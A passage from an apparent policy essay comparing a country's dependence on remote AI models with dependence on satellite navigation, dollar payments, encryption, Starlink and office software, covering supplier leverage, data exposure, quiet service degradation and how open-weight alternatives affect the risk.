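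| Satellite navigation | No | No | Almost immediate | One or two before BeiDou and Galileo, four now | 17 years for Galileo's first services | No |
| Dollar payments | No | No | Days | The United States | Decades, perhaps | Yes, who pays whom |
| Encryption software | Yes | Yes | Existing copies keep working | Many | Months | No, if run locally |
| Starlink | No | No | Minutes | One at its scale | Years | Location and amount of use |
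| Email and office software | Only the data | Open-source versions exist | Minutes | Several | Months | Often |

The speeds given are how fast the supplier could act. Russia, for example, could have closed its pipelines in a day, but it reduced deliveries for more than a year.

Dependence on remote AI looks more dangerous than dependence on oil, gas or rare earths because a country can't stockpile it and might lose access within hours. Remote AI also gives the supplier more information than any other case in the table. GPS satellites don't detect who receives their signals, and a bank's records show that a ministry paid a law firm but not what advice it got. An AI developer may be able to read both the ministry's question and the answer.

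A supplier could also quietly make the service worse, as the Pentagon did with civilian GPS. Anyone with a receiver could detect that by comparing its reading with a known location. It's harder to notice that a model has become slightly worse at drafting contracts, since its answers vary anyway. A government could check for this by regularly giving the model the same set of private test questions.

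Dependence on AI may also go deeper than dependence on satellite navigation. ESA warned that many ship and aircraft crews would find it difficult to return to traditional navigation if satellite signals disappeared. Satellite navigation replaced one skill, whereas AI agents could replace many of the skills an office needs.

On the other hand, a customer can usually switch to another AI model much faster than Europe could launch satellites, and AI lacks the network effect that protects the dollar.

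Which historical case fits best depends on how much better closed models are than open-weight ones. If the gap is small, AI is similar to encryption, and attempts to withhold it will mostly fail. If the gap is large, a country that needs closed models is closer to Ukraine's position with Starlink in 2022, when it had no good alternative and had to accept the supplier's decisions. At the end of 2026, web design looks more like the first situation, while defending a power grid against the best hackers may be closer to the second.
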